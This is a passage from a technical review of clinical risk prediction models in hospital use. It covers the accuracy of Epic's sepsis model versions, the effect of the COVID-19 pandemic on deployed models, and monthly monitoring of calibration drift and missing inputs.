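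Some of the drop to 0.53 may be due to sparse data rather than a flaw in the model. Many patients with sepsis are visibly ill on arrival, and doctors order cultures within an hour or two. That leaves only early scores based on few readings, which would be hard for any model to rank. The lower figures are still the relevant ones for an early-warning system, because an alert has little value after the doctor has ordered the culture.

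### Differences between hospitals

In 2023 Lyons and colleagues published a comparison of version 1 at nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the results for each hospital from them:

| Hospital | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
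| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A higher sepsis rate alone would not change AUROC, so the mix of patients is a better explanation than the rate. The pattern also depends heavily on hospitals A and B, since AUROC has little relation to the sepsis rate among the other seven.

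Ostermayer and colleagues tested version 1 in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston, using 145,885 visits from 2023 and the Sepsis-3 definition. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted staff to 4.9% of patients. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, they calculated a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. That sensitivity overstates the model's performance because it leaves out patients who had an alert but whose sepsis began outside the six hours. Of all 5,433 sepsis cases, 550 (10%) began within six hours after an alert.

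Over the entire hospital stay, sensitivity rose to 41.5% and PPV to 31.4%. But half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Both figures include those late alerts as successes. Similarly, the AUROC of 0.87 at Michigan included scores from after treatment. The model still performed better than chance, since a simulated random alert with almost the same specificity had a sensitivity of only 1.3%.

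Ostermayer and colleagues thought that their patient population, which was mostly Hispanic or Black and lower-income, contributed to the poor results. They did not report accuracy for each group, so this remains a guess. Live alerts could also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that their definition of sepsis required.

Patel and colleagues pooled the published AUROCs for version 1 and obtained 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The entire interval is below the range Epic reported. The pool contains 922,754 hospitalizations but only three studies, the two from Michigan and the nine-hospital comparison, so it represents two groups of hospitals. It omits the AUROC of 0.83 from Cull and colleagues, and it could not include the Houston study, which reported no AUROC.

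The pooled figure is also a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. Patel and colleagues calculated an I² of 99.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between sites exceeded what chance would produce. A hospital like C would have found the model moderately useful for ranking patients, but at A it was barely better than guessing.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in November 2022 and changed most of what the critics had objected to. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It trained the model to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes, and it let hospitals retrain the model on their own patients. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining.

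Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting as soon as each system switched it on. All four had trained it locally. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold to give 60% sensitivity.

| Health system | Test period | Sepsis rate | Threshold | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Nov 2024–Mar 2025 | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
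| Oregon Health & Science University | Aug 2023–Feb 2025 | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | Aug–Sep 2024 | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | Oct 2023–Oct 2024 | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

These AUROCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for version 2. They remained high, at 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Version 2 thus avoids much of the problem that Kamran and colleagues found in version 1.

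The differences between sites are still large. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach the sensitivity that Emory reached at 37, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold even when both have trained the model locally. Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

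The 60% sensitivity also excludes some patients whom the model could not help. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because they are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

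Version 1 continued to score the same patients in the background at all four sites. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition alone can matter. They ran version 2 silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, from March 17 to August 31, 2024. They had trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from the first five months of 2023. They then compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three labels:

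| Definition | Main use | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality measure for hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and scores were identical in all three rows, so the 0.09 gap in AUROC comes entirely from the choice of label. SEP-1 had a higher AUROC than Sepsis-3 but a lower PPV (6.8% versus 11.4%, at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity). SEP-1 cases were less than half as common as Sepsis-3 cases, which lowers PPV.

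The choice of patients mattered at least as much. For Sepsis-3, AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department and 0.92 among those sent home. The patients sent home made up 68% of encounters and rarely had sepsis. They are easy to rank below the seriously ill, so including them raises the overall AUROC. A study restricted to inpatients would have made the same model look much weaker.

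Dutta and colleagues found little loss of accuracy when they excluded scores calculated after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But using only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, so version 2 may still draw on some signs of clinical suspicion.

They also calculated AUROC for each week and detected no drift. With about 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, they had enough data to notice a sudden collapse like the one after the Boston software change. Five and a half months is too short to reveal gradual decay, which took years to become clear in the replays. The result has an advantage over most tests of live models because staff never saw the scores, so their reactions could not have altered the outcomes.

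### Accuracy per patient and per alert

Most of the AUROCs for both versions are based on one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. Nurses deal with individual alerts, and accuracy at that level can be much lower. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared patient-level and prediction-level accuracy on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine's three Boston-area hospitals. The study used version 2 as Epic supplied it, without local training, and staff did not see the scores.

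The first analysis used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. AUROC was 0.86 and PPV was 14.5%, or six false alarms for each true one. The second analysis tested, for each hour of a stay, whether the highest score from the previous two hours predicted the onset of sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62 and PPV was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

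The first method discards false alarms that a sepsis patient triggered more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which gave them less time to trigger a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues then simulated a common remedy for excessive alerts by muting further alerts for eight hours after each one. AUROC dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

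Other tests of version 2 show a smaller drop. Across the four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores predicting sepsis within 12 hours. The Tufts figure may be lower because it averages comparisons between patients at the same hour of their stay. Pooling all hours raises the AUROC because high scores and sepsis are both concentrated soon after arrival. The PPVs agree more closely. At the four systems, 3% to 5% of individual alerts were followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

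Without local training, the model at Tufts had a per-patient AUROC of 0.86 under Sepsis-3, compared with 0.89 for the locally trained model at Mass General Brigham. Much of the improvement over version 1 may therefore come from the new design and labels rather than local training, but this evidence is weak because the patients differed.

### How many hospitals changed versions

Many customers kept using version 1 after Epic released version 2. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organizations were using version 1 in May 2025, and 78 were using version 2. In August 2025, almost three years after the release of version 2, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it and more than 100 organizations still used version 1, according to figures Wong and colleagues obtained from Epic. The counts do not show how many of the organizations still using version 1 had tested it on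 their own patients.

### Decay or a validation gap?

At Michigan, the model's AUROC in 2018–2019 was 0.13 below the low end of Epic's range and 0.20 below the high end. This shortfall was probably almost all a validation gap, because Epic had released the model in 2018 and it had little time to decay at the hospital before the test. In Houston, the hospitals switched on version 1 in December 2022, and the year of poor results that Ostermayer and colleagues reported began four weeks later.

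In the nine-hospital comparison, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 among hospitals that used the same version over the same years, which points to differences in patients and practice between hospitals. Kamran and colleagues found that the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.62 depending on the cut-off time, so the method of testing could by itself account for a shortfall this large.

The model's performance may still have declined before any of these hospitals began using it. Epic's training data were from 2013 to 2015, and treatment, coding and patients could all have changed by 2018. For a hospital, any such loss would be part of the validation gap. Patel and colleagues list change over time as a possible reason for the shortfall, but none of the studies they pooled separated its effect from those of the other possible causes.

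Michigan comes closest to providing two measurements of version 1 at one site. The model's AUROC there was 0.63 in 2018–2019. In 2024–2025 it was at least 0.65, the lowest figure for version 1 in the four-system study. The model therefore appears not to have become less accurate at Michigan in about six years, despite the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020.

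The two figures are not directly comparable. The 2021 study defined sepsis using the CDC criteria and diagnosis codes, while the later one used Sepsis-3. At Mass General Brigham, switching between definitions changed AUROC by up to 0.09. If version 1 is similarly sensitive to the definition, the change could hide a real decline in AUROC of several hundredths. The later study also included emergency patients who went home, which tends to raise AUROC, and excluded nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases because they had no early blood count.

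The evidence establishes a validation gap for version 1, but it doesn't show whether the model's performance also decayed. Michigan has version 1 scores from both periods, so its researchers could test for decay by applying one definition of sepsis to the same kinds of patients in each.

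## What the COVID-19 pandemic did to models already in use

The COVID-19 pandemic made it easier to run the kind of before-and-after comparison that was missing for Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. In the spring of 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations, admitted large numbers of patients with a new disease and moved many clinic visits to telephone or video, while many of the models scoring these patients stayed the same.

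The pandemic was a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changed conditions at a known date. In the replays, gradual drift took years to become clear, so if a model was steady until February 2020 and much worse by April, its age alone is an unlikely cause. The comparison is limited because patients, testing and treatment all changed within the same few weeks, and no unaffected hospitals could serve as a control.

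### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* used the Epic model's scores from four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Boston and St. Louis, between November 2019 and April 2020. The study counted alerts at a threshold of 6, at most one per patient per day, and aligned the weeks by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
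|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week beginning 21 days before the first case to the week beginning 21 days after it, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers attributed the higher share of patients with alerts to hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average.

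The weekly figures suggest that this happened in two stages. By the week beginning on day 14, the hospitals had 30% fewer patients than in the week of the first case, but only 13% more alerts. Most of the rise in the share up to then came from having fewer patients who would not have triggered an alert. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients barely changed, while alerts rose by another 44%. Cancelled operations can't explain this second rise, which most likely came from the arrival of patients with COVID-19, many of whom had a fever and were breathing fast.

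The University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, an inpatient with a fever and rapid breathing had a fair chance of having a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 many such patients had a viral infection, which antibiotics do not treat.

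That account is plausible, but neither publication reports the model's accuracy during those weeks, and it cannbe calculated from the number of alerts alone. If 12% of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were correct, which was the PPV per hospitalization at Michigan in 2018–2019, then 114 alerts a day were correct. With the 410 additional alerts, the daily total rose to 1,363. PPV would have fallen to about 8% if all the additional alerts were false, or risen to 38% if all of them were correct.

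The second possibility is plausible. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so a model that gave them high scores was often identifying people in real danger. Whether such an alert counts as correct depends on how the label defines sepsis. The Sepsis-3 definition doesn't require a bacterial infection, so a patient whose lungs are failing because of a virus can meet it. But hospitals had designed their response to the alert for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert was of little use if it prompted the wrong treatment.

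Switching the alerts off could have been sensible even if accuracy had improved. Karandeep Singh, whose committee made the decision and who co-wrote both publications, told the University of Michigan that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

### A cancer model that missed more deaths

Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of a model that the University of Pennsylvania's health system had used since January 2019 to estimate each cancer outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the estimated risk was at least 10%, the software prompted the clinician to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* compared 141,969 visits from before March 2020 with 67,785 from June to December 2020. The main comparison left out March to May to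 give new habits time to settle.

The model's sensitivity fell from 58.8% (95% confidence interval 55.8% to 61.9%) to 42.3% (36.8% to 47.8%). Of every 100 patients who died within six months, it flagged about 59 before the pandemic and 42 during it, so clinicians would have received no prompt for about 17 more of these patients.

Part of that drop may come from how the team chose patients. They used each patient's first visit in a period and included only patients who appeared in one of the two periods. A patient whose first recorded visit was in early 2019 might have been in treatment for years, while one who first appeared in the second half of 2020 was probably new to the clinics and had a thinner record, which could lower the score even without a pandemic. When the team instead picked a random visit for each patient, sensitivity was higher in both periods and fell less, from 71.5% to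 59.8%.

#### The missing laboratory tests

The model uses laboratory results from the previous six months. The share of visits with no such results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and these visits had an average predicted risk of only 1.5%. Before the pandemic, missing results probably meant in most cases that the patient was too well to need tests. In 2020 they could also mean that a sick patient had stayed home for fear of infection. The model received the same input in both cases, so it gave both patients a low score.

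Parikh and colleagues suspected that missing tests and remote visits had both contributed. By a rough calculation from their averages, missing laboratory results account for less than half of the decline. If only the share of visits without results had changed, the overall average predicted risk would have dropped by about 0.9 percentage points, but it dropped by more than 2. Most of the rest came from visits with results, where the average fell from 16% before the pandemic to 14% later, perhaps because those patients had fewer tests or really were somewhat healthier.

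Remote visits explain even less. They rose from almost none to 26% of all visits, but their average score in the later period was only 0.9 points lower than that of in-person visits. That difference would lower the overall average by about 0.2 points.

#### Why AUROC and calibration held

The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), also reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. The preprint's figures are consistent with this, despite the large loss of sensitivity. Average predicted risk fell from 13.2% to 11.0%, while deaths within six months fell from 7.4% of visits to 6.4%. The model therefore overestimated risk by a factor of about 1.8 before the pandemic and 1.7 during it, so its calibration was on average no worse.

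The threshold stayed at 10%, so as scores fell, the share of visits above it dropped from 35.0% to 28.2%, and some of the patients whose scores fell below it died. AUROC did not reflect this, much as it did not reflect the miscalibrated glucose sensor in the simulation by Leung and colleagues. If the model still ranked patients as well as before, the clinics could have recovered much of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model.

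The decline was long but apparently temporary. From June to December, the share of high-risk visits rose by about 0.8 percentage points a month, which would have reversed most of the initial drop by the end of the year. Parikh and colleagues thought scores were returning to normal because patients were going back to routine care, and they mention no repair to the model. But their sensitivity figure is an average over seven months, so it doesn't show whether detection of deaths recovered too.

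### A veterans' model whose decline began early

The largest study of a live model in this period covers more than five million veterans a year. The US Veterans Health Administration uses its Care Assessment Needs score to find primary-care patients at high risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The version studied, a logistic regression fitted to records from 2016, went into use in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked them against outcomes the following March.

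Because the score is a percentile rank and several of the agency's offices treat the top 10% as high risk, the number of flagged patients cannot surge as it did with the sepsis alerts. PPV fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which Kolla and colleagues estimate led to 18,288 more false positives. AUROC was stable, but the predicted risks were inaccurate for the patients at highest risk, whose scores matter most for these decisions.

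Almost all of the fall in PPV follows from a lower event rate. When a hospital always flags the same share of patients,

PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) / share flagged

The share of veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If sensitivity had stayed the same, PPV would have dropped from 18.3% to about 14.5%, close to the 14.3% that Kolla and colleagues found. They also checked whether changes in the model's inputs, such as fewer office visits and more telehealth, had hurt its performance. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, but refitting the model without the suspect ones did not reduce the drift.

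Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic and link the decline mainly to it, but the dates only partly fit. PPV fell from 18.4% for the scores of December 2018 to 15.7% for those of December 2019, and by then about two thirds of the whole decline had happened. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, so at most the last few weeks of that window fell in the pandemic. Something else must have lowered the recorded event rate that winter, such as a change in admission practice or in how the data were captured.

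The pandemic is a better explanation for the following winter's results, but it also makes the outcome label less reliable. A veteran who was ill enough for hospital but stayed at home to avoid infection counts as a false positive if they survived, even though the model may have been right about the illness.

### Replays across 2020

#### Two German hospitals

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reported no loss of performance and no surge in alerts during the pandemic. Most of the team works for Dedalus HealthCare, the software company that developed the models. They trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital, using data up to 2017, and at a specialist heart and diabetes centre, using data up to 2018. They then ran the models retrospectively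 on data from patients up to 2021.

AUROC did not change significantly between years for any of the six models. At the heart centre, alert rates were also flat, and the sepsis model missed a smaller share of cases during the pandemic than before. The sepsis results at the community hospital are less reassuring:

| Year | Share of patients with sepsis | Share with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
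| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.9% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.1% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.7% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.2% | 0.956 |

The alert rate grew by 45% in three years, although sepsis was as common at the end as at the start. PPV could have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021, even if every patient with sepsis had triggered an alert. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think alerts probably increased because patients' records contained more observations each year, and they note that the trend began before the pandemic. They also found that calibration for sepsis and delirium worsened somewhat at this hospital. When they weighed correct alerts against false ones, they found no significant difference between years at the thresholds they considered relevant.

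Annual figures are too coarse to rule out a short surge like the American one. If the alert rate had doubled for six weeks of 2020 and been normal for the rest of the year, the annual rate would have been about 12% higher. The 2020 rate was 12% higher than the 2019 rate, but the 2019 rate was also 11% higher than the 2018 rate, so the table is consistent with either a brief surge or no surge.

The high, stable AUROCs also provide little evidence about early warning. The team scored patients at the end of their stay, because the diagnosis codes it used for sepsis and delirium don't record when the condition began. Epic's sepsis model also did well at Michigan when researchers counted scores from the whole stay.

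#### Deaths after surgery in Munich

A study from Munich seems to show the opposite. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used software to build 269 models of death in hospital after surgery from 102,666 cases between 2014 and 2019. They tested the models on patients from January to March 2020 and then on patients from April and May, during the first wave. Average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in each period, so a lower death rate can't explain the decline.

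Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust in advance. They gave older data less weight, trained only on the last six months of 2019, and rescaled the numerical inputs. None of these methods prevented the decline. The first two were unlikely to, since even the newest training data came from before the pandemic.

The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because only 22 of the 2,251 patients in the April and May group died. The 95% margin of error around an AUROC of 0.87 is therefore about 0.10 in either direction, so the drop of 0.05 could easily be chance. The paper's very small p-values come from comparing each model's performance before and during the pandemic, across many models, but all the models were evaluated with the same 22 deaths. The drop in the precision-recall area is proportionally much larger and harder to dismiss, though it also depends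 on those deaths.

A newer intensive-care model for kidney injury lost about as much. According to *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, its AUROC fell from 0.88 in development to 0.84 among patients treated during the pandemic, no larger a drop than at seven other hospitals, where it was 0.82.

### Models built on the first wave

Some models were developed during the pandemic and then applied in its later stages. They show how quickly a model can go out of date when a disease and its treatment are changing, though not how the pandemic affected older models.

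Van Raaij, Zahra and colleagues built a model to predict death in hospital among Dutch COVID-19 patients aged 70 or over (*The influence of the dynamic context of the pandemic*). They fitted it to patients from the first wave, in early 2020, using age and other personal details, frailty, and signs of severe disease available within about three hours of admission. Its AUROC was 0.80 in that wave, 0.76 in the second (late 2020) and 0.77 in the third (late 2021). It fell to 0.59 in the fourth (early 2022), with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

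The calibration slope was 0.81 in the second wave, 0.85 in the third and 0.35 in the fourth. If the intercept had been 0, a slope of 0.35 would mean that 62% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% died, as did 38% of patients with a predicted risk of 20%. The fourth-wave estimates are imprecise, but the AUROC interval is entirely below the third wave's interval of 0.72 to 0.82.

By 2022 most older people in the Netherlands had been vaccinated, treatment had improved and the Omicron variant had replaced earlier ones. Any of these changes could have affected which patients died. The model continued to work for more than a year and a half, then lost most of its ability to rank patients between two consecutive waves. A hospital that checked it in late 2021 would have had little reason to expect this decline a few months later.

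In another comparison, large errors appeared much sooner. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* describes a model from the New York City area that greatly overpredicted deaths in the second wave, both in New York and in the Netherlands. Its developers had used data from the first weeks of the pandemic, when doctors were still learning how to treat the disease. A Dutch model from the first wave did reasonably well in both places, though it overpredicted deaths somewhat in New York. Its developers had accounted for how survival improved during the first wave and set the predictions to match the risks at the end of that wave, in August 2020.

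### Which losses belong to the pandemic

| Model | In use when the pandemic began? | What got worse | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 24 US hospitals | Yes | Daily alerts up 43% | Unknown, as accuracy was not measured |
| Death from cancer, Pennsylvania | Yes | Sensitivity, from 59% to 42% | AUROC and calibration, approximately |
| Hospital admission or death, US veterans | Yes | PPV, from 18% to 14%, partly before the pandemic | AUROC |
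| Sepsis, German community hospital | Replay only | Alert rate, rising since before the pandemic | AUROC |
| Death after surgery, Munich | Replay only | Precision-recall area, from 0.22 to 0.07 | AUROC, within a wide margin of error |
| Death from COVID-19, Netherlands | No, built on the first wave | AUROC and calibration, sharply in the fourth wave | AUROC, mostly, for three waves |

None of the three models in live use was shown to have become worse at ranking patients by risk, though the sepsis model's ranking may have worsened, improved or stayed the same. In Pennsylvania, scores fell below a fixed threshold, and among the veterans, the model kept flagging the same share of patients as the event rate fell. Both problems would have affected staff, but a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed them.

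Only the Pennsylvania model showed signs of recovering on its own. Sepsis alerts were at their highest level when the count ended in April 2020, PPV among the veterans was lowest in the last period measured, and the alert rate at the German community hospital was still rising in 2021. Recovery is plausible where the cause was a temporary interruption, such as missed blood tests, but less likely where habits changed permanently, as they may have with telehealth.

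A before-and-after comparison also attributes to the pandemic any other changes that were under way in the same months. The veterans' figures and the German alert rates both contain trends that started too early for the pandemic to have caused them. Comparing hospitals that the virus reached at different times is a better test. In the Perth replay by Williams and colleagues, bed forecasts were worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave, nearly two years after the American hospitals. If the model's age alone had caused the errors, they would not be expected to peak in that quarter. This comparison still can't show which part of the disruption mattered, because a wave changes a hospital's patients, testing and admission decisions at the same time.

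## Deployed models followed month by month

A hospital that measures a model's accuracy regularly from launch can see when it starts to fall, which can't be learned by comparing one period before March 2020 with one after. Few teams have published such regular measurements for a model in live use. The most detailed record covers four models in a single organization.

### Four unchanged systems

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models' weights, inputs or alert thresholds during that time. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. Each cell below gives the values at validation,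 in months 0 to 5 after launch, and from month 6 on.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D, imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

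What System A's later figures meant for patients depends on whether Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, which the article leaves open. If so, the calibration equation gives these risks:

| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 65% |

Predictions below about 22% were then too low, and those above it were too high. Only about 9% of System A's patients went to intensive care, so most of the system's patients presumably had predictions below 22%, which understated their risk.

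If Kopanitsa instead estimated the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, the average predicted risk was roughly 12%, compared with an actual 9%. A predicted risk of 5% would then have been about right, but a predicted risk of 50% would have corresponded to an actual risk below 30%. Under either interpretation, the model overestimated risk for patients with high scores, but it is unclear whether it underestimated risk for patients with low scores.

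The validation data came from the same organization, so differences between hospitals can't explain the losses. A gap could still have opened at launch, when the models moved from past records to live data. In Kopanitsa's checks with other cut-off dates, the slope averaged over the four systems was 0.08 below its validation value in the first three months, 0.11 in the first six and 0.14 in the first nine. Those averages fit a slope that started 0.05 below validation and fell steadily by about 0.02 a month. From month 6 on, the average shortfall was 0.23, so most of it was probably decay.

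Kopanitsa concludes that calibration failed earlier and more consistently than discrimination. Systems A and B fit this pattern: in the first six months, their AUROC fell by only 0.01 while their slopes fell by 0.13. System D fits it less well because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four, while its slope ended closest to 1.

AUROC and calibration slope are also linked. If a model's scores stay as spread out as before and follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the event, a drop in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78 by itself lowers the slope to about 0.85. That would account for about half of the drop in System A's slope.

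These AUROCs fell faster than those in the replays of gradual change, such as the replay of the Veterans Affairs kidney models, whose AUROC held steady for nine years. This is possibly because a replay usually uses completed records, while a live model has only the data available when it runs.

### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa measured what share of expected inputs was missing at each prediction and how late the data were, then tested how strongly these and other changes were associated with the calibration slope. A coefficient of −0.42 means that the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing data rose by one standard deviation.

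| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Different inputs available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Different event rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Different patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

All four confidence intervals for demographics include zero, probably partly because the patients changed little. System A's event rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, and a change of that size moves the calibration intercept by about 0.05 at most, far less than the observed −0.36.

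The missing inputs were ones that an acute-care model depends on. In Systems A and B, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and nursing documentation.

Suppose the 71-year-old woman with the kidney infection gets worse at noon, but her nurse doesn't enter the new readings until the end of the shift. Until then, the model uses her morning readings and underestimates her risk. In the next bed, a man who has recovered keeps a high score because the model is still using his fast heart rate from the night before. Late data can make low scores too low and high scores too high, which lowers the slope below 1.

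The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Kopanitsa is the sole author and anonymized the systems, so outsiders cannot check the results against what happened at the organization. The regressions show only associations. Missing data increased over the same months that calibration worsened, and any two steady trends will correlate. The pooled regression included a term for time, which reduces this problem, but each system had only about 18 to 24 monthly data points. Kopanitsa also reports that missing and late data changed before or alongside calibration, but does not say how many weeks of warning they gave. No one restored the missing data to see whether calibration recovered.

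*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time a model runs. The record holds the model's inputs and output and, where possible, what staff did next and what happened to the patient. The University Hospital of Bern piloted MedLog with BEACON, a model that predicts circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care and updates its scores every five minutes. The pilot covered 212 admissions over 114 days.

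Noori and colleagues looked at scores from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest test for lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor might have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement.

They think the model partly treats a recent test as a sign that staff are worried, much as version 1 of Epic's sepsis model appeared to respond to doctors' orders. Differences between patients may also explain some of the gap. Doctors repeat the test less often in people who look stable, and it is harder to predict when one of them will suddenly collapse.

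BEACON's developers anticipated this problem and tested for it before launch, but found only a minor effect. They had excluded moments with no lactate or blood-pressure measurement from both training and testing, and old data mattered most at those moments.

This fault was presumably present from the first day, so it isn't decay. It could cause decay if the unit started testing lactate less often, because equally sick patients would get lower scores. Something similar may have happened in Pennsylvania when cancer patients missed their blood tests.

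The alarms may also affect how recent the data are. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms and 60% of comparable times without an alarm. If the alarms prompted some of those tests, patients with high scores have more recent results than patients with wrongly low scores. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may instead have ordered the tests because they noticed the same deterioration the model detected.

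### A new test kit and a new laboratory code

Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model with 48 inputs to estimate each chronic patient's risk of hospital admission within a year, which helps decide how often nurses follow up. The team trained the model on data from January 2018 to January 2019. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs flagged a change in LDH values in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

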